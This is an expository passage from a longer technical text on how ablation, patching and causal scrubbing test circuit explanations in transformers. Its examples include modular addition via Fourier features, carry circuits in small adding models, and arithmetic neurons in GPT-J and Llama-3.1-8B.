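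Counterfactual ablation needs a second set of inputs, chosen as carefully as the first. If each sum and its partner in the second set have the same first number, the ablation preserves the information about that number. A component that reads the first number would then look irrelevant, even if the model could not add without it.

### The controls

Removing almost any part of a network can do damage, so a large effect does not prove that the researcher chose the right part. A matched control removes the same number of other units from the same layers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used one on a 51-million-parameter transformer trained on short stories and a memory task. Each prompt in the memory task contains a secret code, one of 512 codewords, followed by other text and then a request for the code. The task involves no arithmetic, and Xu uses "probe" to mean these test prompts,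 not a trained classifier.

Xu picked out four of the 16 heads in the first layer because their outputs came to vary much more between prompts as the model learned the task. Ablation played no part in the choice, so it could serve as an independent check. Xu then zeroed different sets of heads in the fully trained model:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy on the memory task | Loss on ordinary text |
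|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The chosen four (3, 6, 14, 15) | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Head 3 only | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 only | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 only | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 only | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| Matched control (0, 1, 5, 7) | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| A random set | 0.831 | 1.754 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The loss column makes the control more convincing. Removing the control heads harmed the model's handling of ordinary text almost as much as removing the chosen four, so the model does use them, though not to recall the code. Removing all 16 heads gives an upper limit on what this layer contributes, and the chosen four account for 97% of that drop in accuracy.

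The accuracy losses from removing each head separately add up to 0.366, about half of the 0.692 that the model loses when all four are removed at once. Tested alone, head 3 looks no more important than a random set. The heads evidently compensate for one another to some extent, so a researcher who tested them only one at a time could have dismissed most of the circuit.

One matched set is still a small sample, and in a model this small one could test all 495 ways to choose four heads from the other twelve. Removing control heads can also lower accuracy. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu removed six heads thought to help continue repeated patterns, and accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing a matched control set lowered it to 10.6%, which suggests that about a third of the original drop had little to do with which heads Xu had picked.

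### Causal scrubbing

A keep-only test changes only what lies outside the circuit. Everything inside keeps its normal value, so the test cannot check what those values represent. Causal scrubbing, the method in Redwood Research's post, also makes replacements inside the circuit. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a graph and matches each of its variables to a part of the model. The procedure is then:

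1. Draw an input at random and work backwards from the model's output.
2. For each part that should represent a variable, find another random input on which that variable has the same value, and use the part's activation from there.
3. For each part that should be irrelevant, use its activation from any random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into the matched parts, with new inputs each time, until reaching the start of the network.
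5. Average the score over many runs and compare it with the model's normal score.

Suppose we claim that a neuron holds the carry from the units column. In a run on 47 + 85, we could replace its activation with the one from 16 + 37, because 6 + 7 also produces a carry. If later components depend on the exact units sum (12 in the first case, 13 in the second), the answer may change, which would count as evidence against the claim. In the carry network, zeroing h₂ leaves every answer correct, but scrubbing the claim that h₁ holds the carry and nothing else matters would leave only about 91% correct.

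Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it makes all the permitted replacements at once. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances, and a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. The researchers had one claim about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and two more about how those heads get it. Testing the first claim with one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which one they added, and testing all three together recovered 72%.

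In a second experiment, the researchers tested the standard account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, in which one head marks each token with the token before it and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time. This account recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% when they allowed information to flow along several more routes.

A good causal scrubbing score does not prove an explanation correct, because the method cannot separate two quantities that always agree in the data. If a dataset of sums contains no cascades, then "the digits in this column sum to ten or more" always agrees with "this column produces a carry", and no permitted swap could show which one a neuron represents. An explanation can also score too well by omitting parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

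It is also unclear how high a score should be. In a later comment on the post, one of the researchers regretted thinking they knew how to interpret these percentages. According to another comment, explanations of modular addition held up "quite well" under a hand-written version of the test, but the comment gives no figures.

### Validating circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) combined several of these tests on very small units. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights, up to about 999 in every 1,000, to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

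"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports a search for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 on each task with every other node fixed at its mean over the training text. A loss of 0.15 means the correct token gets a probability of about 86%. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

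The search accepts a circuit only if it reaches the target loss, so the circuits it finds pass the keep-only test partly because they were selected to. The knockout test is more informative here. When Gao and colleagues ablated the circuits and left everything else intact, performance on the tasks fell severely. The keep-only result is also a little weaker because they rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits before scoring it, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

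They preferred mean ablation to activation patching because patching produced incomplete circuits. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them doesn't disturb the nodes that copy the name, and the circuit omits those nodes. Replacing the nodes' activations with their means over the training text does disturb them.

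Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. This held for only some of their tasks. Causal scrubbing also requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on the training text. Fixing the node at its mean tests only one value, and the full requirement was much harder to meet in early experiments.

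The defense of mean ablation is that setting excluded nodes to an unnatural value should usually lower a circuit's score rather than raise it, and that the knockout test provides a further check. But the knockout test shows only that the circuit is necessary. If ordinary variation in the excluded nodes can change the answer, then those nodes are relevant, and the circuit does not fully explain how the model handles that variation.

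Gao and colleagues also tested their account of one circuit on the complete model, with nothing ablated. To decide whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two, the model appears to average a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake when they gave it long nested lists.

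## Ablation in small transformers trained to add

Nanda and colleagues worked out a candidate algorithm from the weights and activations of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They then removed the quantities the algorithm relies on and, separately, everything else. Later studies of modular and column addition use versions of these two tests, but they differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and how far the results support the stated algorithm.

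### The Fourier algorithm

Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. If we turn it by *a* marks and then by *b* marks, it ends at the mark for *a* + *b*, and it wraps around at 113 without any extra step. The model uses several such dials, which turn at different speeds. A dial's speed is its frequency, a whole number *k*, and each 1 added to the number turns the dial through the angle

*w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113

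Adding 113 turns it through exactly *k* full circles, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 share a position.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the model does the following for each frequency:

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(*w*ₖ*a*), sin(*w*ₖ*a*), cos(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ*b*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

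   sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) sin(*w*ₖ*c*)

The logit of *c* is a weighted sum of this last cosine over the frequencies. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

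With a single frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong answers. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, but at frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for 37. At frequency 35, the cosine for 45 is −0.990, so adding the two waves separates the candidates. The model has five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, their cosines add up to 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

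### Ablating frequencies

The unit in the main ablations is a frequency, which is not a physical part of the network like a neuron or a head. To remove one, Nanda and colleagues work on the model's finished logits:

1. For each candidate answer, write its logits on all 12,769 input pairs in a 113 × 113 table.
2. Rewrite the table as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*. This is a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and it loses no information.
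3. Set the coefficients of the chosen frequencies to zero.
4. Turn the result back into logits and compute the loss.

Each of these waves averages zero over all the pairs, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same operation here.

There are 56 distinct frequencies, since *k* and 113 − *k* give the same wave. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm, so those 51 serve as a control. Removing all 51 together cut the test loss by 70%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues describe them as 95% of the frequencies, but 51 out of 56 is 91%.

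The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so this improvement raised the typical probability only from about 0.99999976 to 0.99999993. Still, the result shows that the other frequencies contribute nothing useful to the answers.

Removing the key frequencies brought performance down to chance or below. A model that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. In four more models, which differed only in their random starting weights, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. A loss above 4.73 means that what remains favours wrong answers. These four models used the same algorithm with different key frequencies, three or four in each.

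These tests cannot show how the network produces the waves, because they depend only on the logits. A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers and happened to produce identical logits would get the same scores on all of them.

### What the weights add

To rule out a network like that, Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights between the neurons and the logits. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a matrix that converts the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. Ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency, make up almost all of this matrix, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

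Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so it can act like a probe. When Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto the ten directions, a multiple of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance along each one. These directions come from the model's output weights, unlike those of an ordinary probe, so the next step of the computation uses them.

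They also allow ablations inside the network:

| Change to the model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 neurons with a formula in one frequency each | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*) in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |

The circuit passes the first two ablations, a keep-only test and a knockout test. The last two go further by replacing activations with the values the algorithm implies. The 433 neurons make up 85% of the layer, and a short polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of each neuron's variance.

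The ablations and the weights together are strong evidence for the last step of the algorithm, in which the output weights turn waves of *a* + *b* into logits. The evidence for the previous step is weaker, because several procedures could produce those waves, and later studies disagree about which one the network uses.

The embedding contains six frequencies of noticeable size, but only five have a significant role in later parts of the model, which shows that a model can encode a frequency without making significant use of it.

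Nanda and colleagues also ablated larger components. Setting the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, about five times the loss from uniform guessing, so part of the damage must be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Zero or mean ablation of the skip connection around the MLP didn't change accuracy, and the loss stayed below one millionth. This result justified analysing only the path through the neurons.

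The predicted cosines fit less well in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. With a dropout rate of 0.2, models used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues applied the same ablations throughout training to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. Their model quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The sudden jump in test accuracy might suggest that the model finds the algorithm all at once.

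They defined two measures to check this:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only a constant and the waves of *a* + *b* at the key frequencies remain in the logits. It is a keep-only test.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed and everything else remains. It is a knockout test.

The excluded loss uses training pairs because a half-trained model can answer those either from memory or with the algorithm. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the model is increasingly relying on the algorithm for answers it used to get from memory.

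This happened from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. The restricted loss began to fall during the same period, well before the test loss did. The test loss didn't drop sharply until epochs 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removed most of what the model had memorised. So the circuit formed gradually, but the memorised answers masked it.

Both measures need the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished model, so they can trace a run's progress only after training ends. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. It gave broadly similar results.

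### Testing against random frequencies

The key frequencies are also the largest ones, and removing the largest part of any signal is likely to do damage. A fairer test compares them with random sets of the same number of frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) includes this control for networks that add modulo 31. It ranks frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, keeps or removes the top *k*, and compares the result with 20 random draws for each network. The experiment covered two training rules and five random seeds. For every *k* from 2 to 14, keeping the top frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing them reduced accuracy more.

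Unlike the logit ablations, this test intervenes on the input side, so it supports the claim that the rest of the network uses those frequencies. But the circuit is not very small, since networks trained by standard backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 distinct frequencies modulo 31 to recover 95% of their accuracy.

A keep-only test on the logits can also succeed when the account of the neurons is incomplete. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that a transformer with layer normalisation reached 99.98% test accuracy with only the top five frequencies left in its logits, but the dominant frequencies explained at most about 54% of the variance in its MLP activations. The high accuracy is still good evidence about what the output needs.

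### Running the adding module on its own

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) took the adding part out of a transformer and ran it separately, instead of ablating the rest of the model. Their model adds modulo 59, with some of the numbers replaced by variables. For example, it might be given *b* = 17 and have to compute *b* + 19. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its only MLP is in the second layer.

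They proposed that the second head finds the two numbers and that the MLP adds them, whether or not a variable was involved. If so, this formula should be enough for the addition:

logits = *U* · MLP(*V*(*a*) + *V*(*b*))

Here *V* is the transformation that the second head applies to a number's embedding, and *U* is the unembedding. The formula leaves out the first layer, all information about positions, and the attention weights that normally select the numbers. It gives the correct sum for all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs (99.94%), although the training data omitted about 30% of them. Random guessing would be correct about 1.7% of the time.

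The isolated module is therefore sufficient for modular addition, but this alone does not show that the full model uses it in the same way. To test this, Exoo and colleagues compared the MLP's actual input with *V*(*a*) + *V*(*b*). The two vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and shuffling the numbers as a control made the match much worse. Linear probes could predict the model's answer from activations after the MLP but not before it. These results make it likely that the full model adds in the MLP, though the detailed analysis covers one training run. The test treats the MLP as a single unit, so it does not show how the neurons do the addition. To study that, Exoo and colleagues compared neurons with the Fourier algorithm's predictions.

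### Locating column addition in a one-layer model

To find where a transformer calculates each digit of a sum, Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition In Transformers*, 2023) trained a one-layer model with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. They then ablated the residual stream at each of the 18 token positions, one at a time. (They describe this as mean ablation in the main text and zero ablation in the appendix.) The average loss rose to between 0.32 and 1.18 when they ablated any of the six positions from the equals sign to the second-to-last token, and was 0.07 for every other position. They concluded that the model does all its calculations in those six steps and computes each digit one step before writing it.

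This result is weaker evidence about the algorithm than it appears. According to the appendix, Quirke and Barez ablated the residual stream after the model's only attention layer. After that layer, each position affects only the token predicted from it, so any one-layer transformer of this kind would show the same pattern, whatever algorithm it used.

Their ablations of single heads are more informative. On questions with no carries, replacing one head's output with its mean raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. The appendix numbers the heads differently and gives a loss of 4.7 for the important one, but it also shows only one important head. The other two heads serve as controls of equal size, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses this head for the digit sums.

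Questions without carries cannot show that the other heads handle carries. Quirke and Barez based that claim mainly on which digits each head attends to. They also proposed that the MLP looks up the answer digit in a memorised table with 60 entries, one for each combination of two states of one head, three of another and ten of the third. They say they have not proved this experimentally. Their account did correctly predict that the model would fail on long cascades of carries.

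### Removing the carried one

If a component adds the carried one, removing it should make the digits that receive a carry exactly one too low and leave the others unchanged. Kruthoff tested for this pattern in two-layer models that add three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. In 152 + 273 = 425, for example, the tens column produces a carry, and without it the answer would be 325.

Kruthoff zeroed two components in the second layer: its more important attention head, which he calls the decision head, and its MLP. The table gives the share of correct digits for each type of sum, averaged over six models:

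| Carries in the sum | Head zeroed: hundreds | Head zeroed: tens | MLP zeroed: hundreds | MLP zeroed: tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Into the hundreds only | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Into the tens only | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Into both, produced separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Into both, as a cascade | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The units digit, which never receives a carry, stayed at least 96% correct throughout. Without the MLP, accuracy collapsed only for digits that should receive a carry. When Kruthoff added one to each of those digits and rescored them, nearly all the wrong ones became correct. Removing a component that only helped with difficult sums would be unlikely to cause such a regular error. The digits that need no carry serve as a control within the same questions.

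Zeroing the decision head had the opposite effect. Every digit that needed a carry was still correct, but the model often added a one where it should not. Kruthoff concludes that the head helps decide where a carry belongs and that the MLP then adds it. The evidence for the MLP's role is stronger, because results for the head varied widely between models. The spread was about 0.38, so an average near one half could combine models that nearly always add an unneeded one with models that seldom do.

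Kruthoff then looked for the neurons in the MLP responsible for the carry. He selected those that were more active on sums with carries than on sums without, which gave about 86 of the 128 neurons in one model. Zeroing them removed the carry every time and left all other digits correct. The selectivity is impressive, but 86 neurons are two-thirds of the layer, and he reports no comparison with random sets of the same size.

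Components had less distinct roles in some models. When the MLP had 1,024 neurons, zeroing the whole layer usually reduced accuracy on sums of every kind, although Kruthoff could still identify about 650 neurons that mattered for carrying. For some models trained on less data, zeroing about 64 selected neurons reduced accuracy on carries only to 57%. In three-layer models, ablating any single head had no significant effect, probably because the decision is spread across heads in two layers.

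### Carries that pass through several columns

Kruthoff's models handle cascades, but with three-digit numbers a cascade can pass through only one column. Longer numbers require a more general method, and Quirke and colleagues propose one in the latest version of their paper. Besides the digit sum, each column gets one of three labels:

- 0 if its digits sum to 8 or less, so it cannot produce a carry
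- 1 if they sum to 10 or more, so it must produce one
- U, for uncertain, if they sum to exactly 9

The units column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there gets the label 0. To find the carry out of a column, the model starts with that column's label. If the label is U, the model moves right until it reaches a column labeled 0 or 1, and takes that label. Quirke and colleagues call the result the resolved carry. In 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1, so the resolved carry out of the leftmost column is 1 and the answer, 1003, begins with a 1.

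The researchers trained 46 models, of which 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Two of these only subtract. In each of the other 27, they ran an automated search for nodes that could carry out each sub-task. A node is an attention head or an MLP at one token position. Each candidate had to attend to the right digits, appear at a suitable position and come after the nodes it depends on. They then ablated each candidate to check that the expected answers changed. In one five-digit model, for example, ablating a head at the last digit of the question affected the four highest answer digits but not the lowest two. This fits the head's proposed role of resolving the carry out of the tens column.

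All 27 models contained the full set of sub-tasks in a workable order, though different heads performed them. But the search covers only nodes that fit the proposed algorithm, so it could miss others that matter. A keep-only test can check for such omissions. Quirke and colleagues ran one on a five-digit addition model, keeping the 48 nodes on their map and replacing the other 104 with their means. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, or 62% when they used resampled values instead of means. It retained none when they kept 48 random nodes.

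The random control is easy to beat, because a random set that lacks even one essential node may fail completely. Models that both add and subtract provided a more demanding comparison. For a six-digit model, the map preserved 89% of accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative answer. Putting back roughly ten nodes raised the subtraction figures to at least 94%, whereas randomly chosen nodes made little difference until about 80 were put back.

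The missing nodes included three heads that deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Ablating nodes one at a time had not identified their role because each head is individually redundant. When Quirke and colleagues patched all three with activations from another question, the answer digit changed every time, but patching only one had almost no effect.

### Closing the resolved-carry gap

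Finding nodes for each column's label does not show that a model combines the labels into a resolved carry. Quirke and colleagues say earlier work had left this gap, and they tried to close it by intervening on four models, two that only add and two that also subtract. When they swapped in activations from questions that differed only in the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depends on that carry changed. Swaps between questions with the same deciding carry did not change that digit. They also gradually moved the input of the MLP that combines the carry with the digit sum from its no-carry value to its carry value. The output jumped at a threshold, as expected if the MLP treats the carry as either present or absent.

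These results come close to the strongest kind of circuit claim because the answers changed in the specific way the algorithm predicts. They show that a resolved carry reaches the answer positions and that the model uses it there. They do not identify a head that selects the deciding column, and the researchers could not clearly locate the carry's source in models for longer numbers. So the causal evidence for the resolved carry comes from these four models, and the case for the rest of the family depends mostly on the search and ablations.

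No single node was necessary for delivering the carry, although patching succeeded. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that ablation and patching depend on quantities that are generally unrelated, so these results need not conflict. In the duplicated carry circuit, for example, patching a carry into one copy was enough to change the answer. Changing one of the three borrow heads, however, was not enough to override the other two. A node can therefore be relevant even if ablating or patching it alone does not change the answer.

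### Patching a carry during multiplication

Multiplication gives a finer test of whether a model holds the carry itself, because the carries take many values. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Their best model got 89% of answers exactly right when spaces separated the digits, and only 1% without the spaces. Each column of the long multiplication has a sum *S* of digit products and receives a carry γ, which can be as large as 30. The answer digit is

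*d* = (*S* + γ) mod 10

They patched the whole residual stream at one position, usually the space just before the digit. They replaced it with the stream from another question that had the same column sum, or the closest available, but a different carry. Suppose the column sum is 83 and the carry is 10, so the total is 93 and the digit is 3. If the patch brings in a carry of 5, the total should become 88 and the digit 8.

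For the thousands digit, Satariyan and colleagues patched carries of 5 into questions with carries of 10. The digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other position at those layers had almost no effect. They don't count the sixth layer, which is the last, as evidence because the stream there directly determines the output, so a patch would necessarily transfer the other question's answer.

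Matching the column sums was essential. In a separate check on the next column, patching every layer with an average over unmatched questions produced the predicted digit only about 10% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% for matched ones. The unmatched average mixes different column sums, so it changes more than the carry.

Changing the difference between the two carries shifted the thousands digit by the corresponding amount in 95% to 100% of cases, so the model stores the size of the carry and not just whether one exists. Three of the other columns gave only partial shifts. In the ten-thousands column, the carry appeared first at the neighbouring answer position, and patching the column's own position had no effect until the fifth layer, where it worked in 15% of cases.

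Matching the two questions on *S* keeps the experiment clean, but it also means that a patch transferring only the carry γ gives the same digit as one transferring the total *S* + γ. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using pairs whose column sums end in different digits. For example, suppose the other question has a sum of 86 and a carry of 5, for a total of 91. Patching it into the question with a sum of 83 should give 8 if the position holds only the carry, and 1 if it holds the total.

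## Ablation in language models that do arithmetic

The small models discussed so far learned only arithmetic. A language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, which makes ablations harder to design and interpret.

Researchers can test a language model on every sum of two numbers up to 100, but not on every way of asking for it, and the wording can matter a great deal. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 92% of questions like "What day is three days after Friday?" but only 41% when the question asked for the day of a deadline. An ablation result for one wording may therefore not hold for another. Researchers also tend to discard questions that the model gets wrong, so the circuits they find explain only its correct answers.

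Components also serve many tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. When the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, depending on the search method. With single neurons as units, the gap was 27 to 29 points. So if arithmetic fails after researchers ablate a few heads and MLPs, the researchers may just have broken something that every task needs. They have to test other tasks to rule this out.

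A language model may use several mechanisms in parallel to do arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes two pathways for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the sum and the other computes its last digit.

### Early circuit claims

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) uses activation patching to trace arithmetic through language models. In this account, attention carries the numbers to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the result. Later researchers have kept this outline but disagree about what the MLPs do.

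In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that the MLPs use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 47 + 85, one neuron might favour answers between 100 and 150, another even answers, and a third answers ending in 2. Together they favour 132, although none of them computes it.

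*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports the same kinds of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum, and shows that they contribute to the model's output. The claim that there is no algorithm has been more controversial, because a neuron that responds to even results could equally be part of a larger, organised procedure.

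### Building and writing out a sum in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a procedure, a relative of the Fourier algorithm in small modular models. They worked mainly on GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers, and used sums of two numbers below 100. They modelled the residual stream at the token for a number *a* as

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

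The brackets hold nine values: the number itself and a cosine and sine for each period *T*. At period 10, for example, the cosine and sine put all numbers with the same last digit at the same point on a circle. The matrix *C*, fitted by regression, maps the nine values to a vector in the residual stream.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in the fitted helix for the original number. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the logit of the original answer should recover. That logit rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The unshuffled helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't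 all that the model stores about a number.

They then turned to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs there achieved 95% of the effect of patching all of them. These were the MLPs in layers 14 to 27, apart from 15, 24 and 25. Two further interventions suggested a division of labour:

- **Replacing an MLP's output with its best fit to helix(*a* + *b*).** The fit preserved more and more of the MLP's effect through layers 14 to 18, then became worse from layer 19.
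- **Patching only the path from an MLP straight to the logits.** This separates the MLP's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later components. In layers 14 to 18, most of the effect went through later components. From layer 19, more of it was direct.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and MLPs 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. The inputs to individual neurons support this, since they depend mainly on *a* and *b* separately before layer 19 and mainly on *a* + *b* afterwards. When they kept only 1% of the model's neurons active and fixed the rest at their means, the model still answered 80% of prompts. When they also replaced the inputs of the active neurons with fitted formulas, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

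This is good evidence that the sum exists in helical form partway through the network and that later layers use it. The evidence on how the model combines two helices into one is much weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that step. They also found that the helix for the sum had a weaker causal role in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J.

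### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do much of the adding. They began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving six steps around it. It might instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 to February.

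The first experiment used distributed alignment search to find the layer that combines the two inputs. This method searches for a few directions in the residual stream along which patching changes the answer as if one variable, such as the starting month, had changed. Just before the layer-18 MLP, patching either input of a month, weekday or hour question gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of cases. After the MLP, patching an input no longer worked reliably, but patching the result worked in 85% to 98% of cases. On plain addition, patching a single input worked in only about 62% to 64% of cases, although patching the result worked in 97%.

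Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks to find out which kind of result the MLP produces. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with February. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete an addition prompt with 14. Patching in this second direction gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model added an extra hundred and wrote 114, and never made the model name a month. The model's answers also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. The activations must therefore hold the sum before it wraps around, which is hard to reconcile with a rotation around the circle of months.

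The next step was to find the neurons. For the fixed vector **d** that each neuron adds to the residual stream, Feucht and colleagues measured how much lies in the directions **R** that hold the result:

write score = ‖**R****d**‖ / ‖**d**‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to those directions. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye from the addition scores, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, exceeded it. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one neuron for hours, which they set aside.

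This selection did not involve removing any neurons, so ablation is a separate check. The table shows the model's accuracy after Feucht and colleagues zeroed either the 28 neurons or everything else in that layer's MLP. For the three cyclic tasks, the table covers steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
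| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

For addition, keeping only 28 of the layer's roughly 14,000 neurons preserves most of the model's accuracy, while removing those 28 and keeping the others reduces it to 24%. Both tests leave the rest of the network intact, so the 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for this layer's contribution, but not for addition as a whole. Accuracy without them is still far above chance, so the model has other ways to reach many of the answers.

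This experiment and the one on new wordings below both lack a control that ablates 28 random neurons. Ablating a random set would probably do little damage, so a more informative control would ablate 28 other neurons with equally large activations. This would show how much of the drop comes from losing any strong signal. The choice of zero also matters for at least one neuron, because its activation is always negative and ablation gives it a value it doesn't normally take.

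Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations with wordings they had not used to find the neurons:

| Question | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, plain rewording | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| Weekday of a deadline | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| Month of a birthday | 51% | 52% | 34% |
| Month a baby is due | 19% | 27% | 13% |
| Hour of a flight | 39% | 20% | 23% |
| Hour, in 24-hour time | 86% | 79% | 48% |

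Zeroing the neurons lowers accuracy for all six wordings, so the claim that the model uses them generalises well. The claim that they are sufficient does not generalise to the question about a flight, where the model does slightly worse with only these neurons than with only the others.

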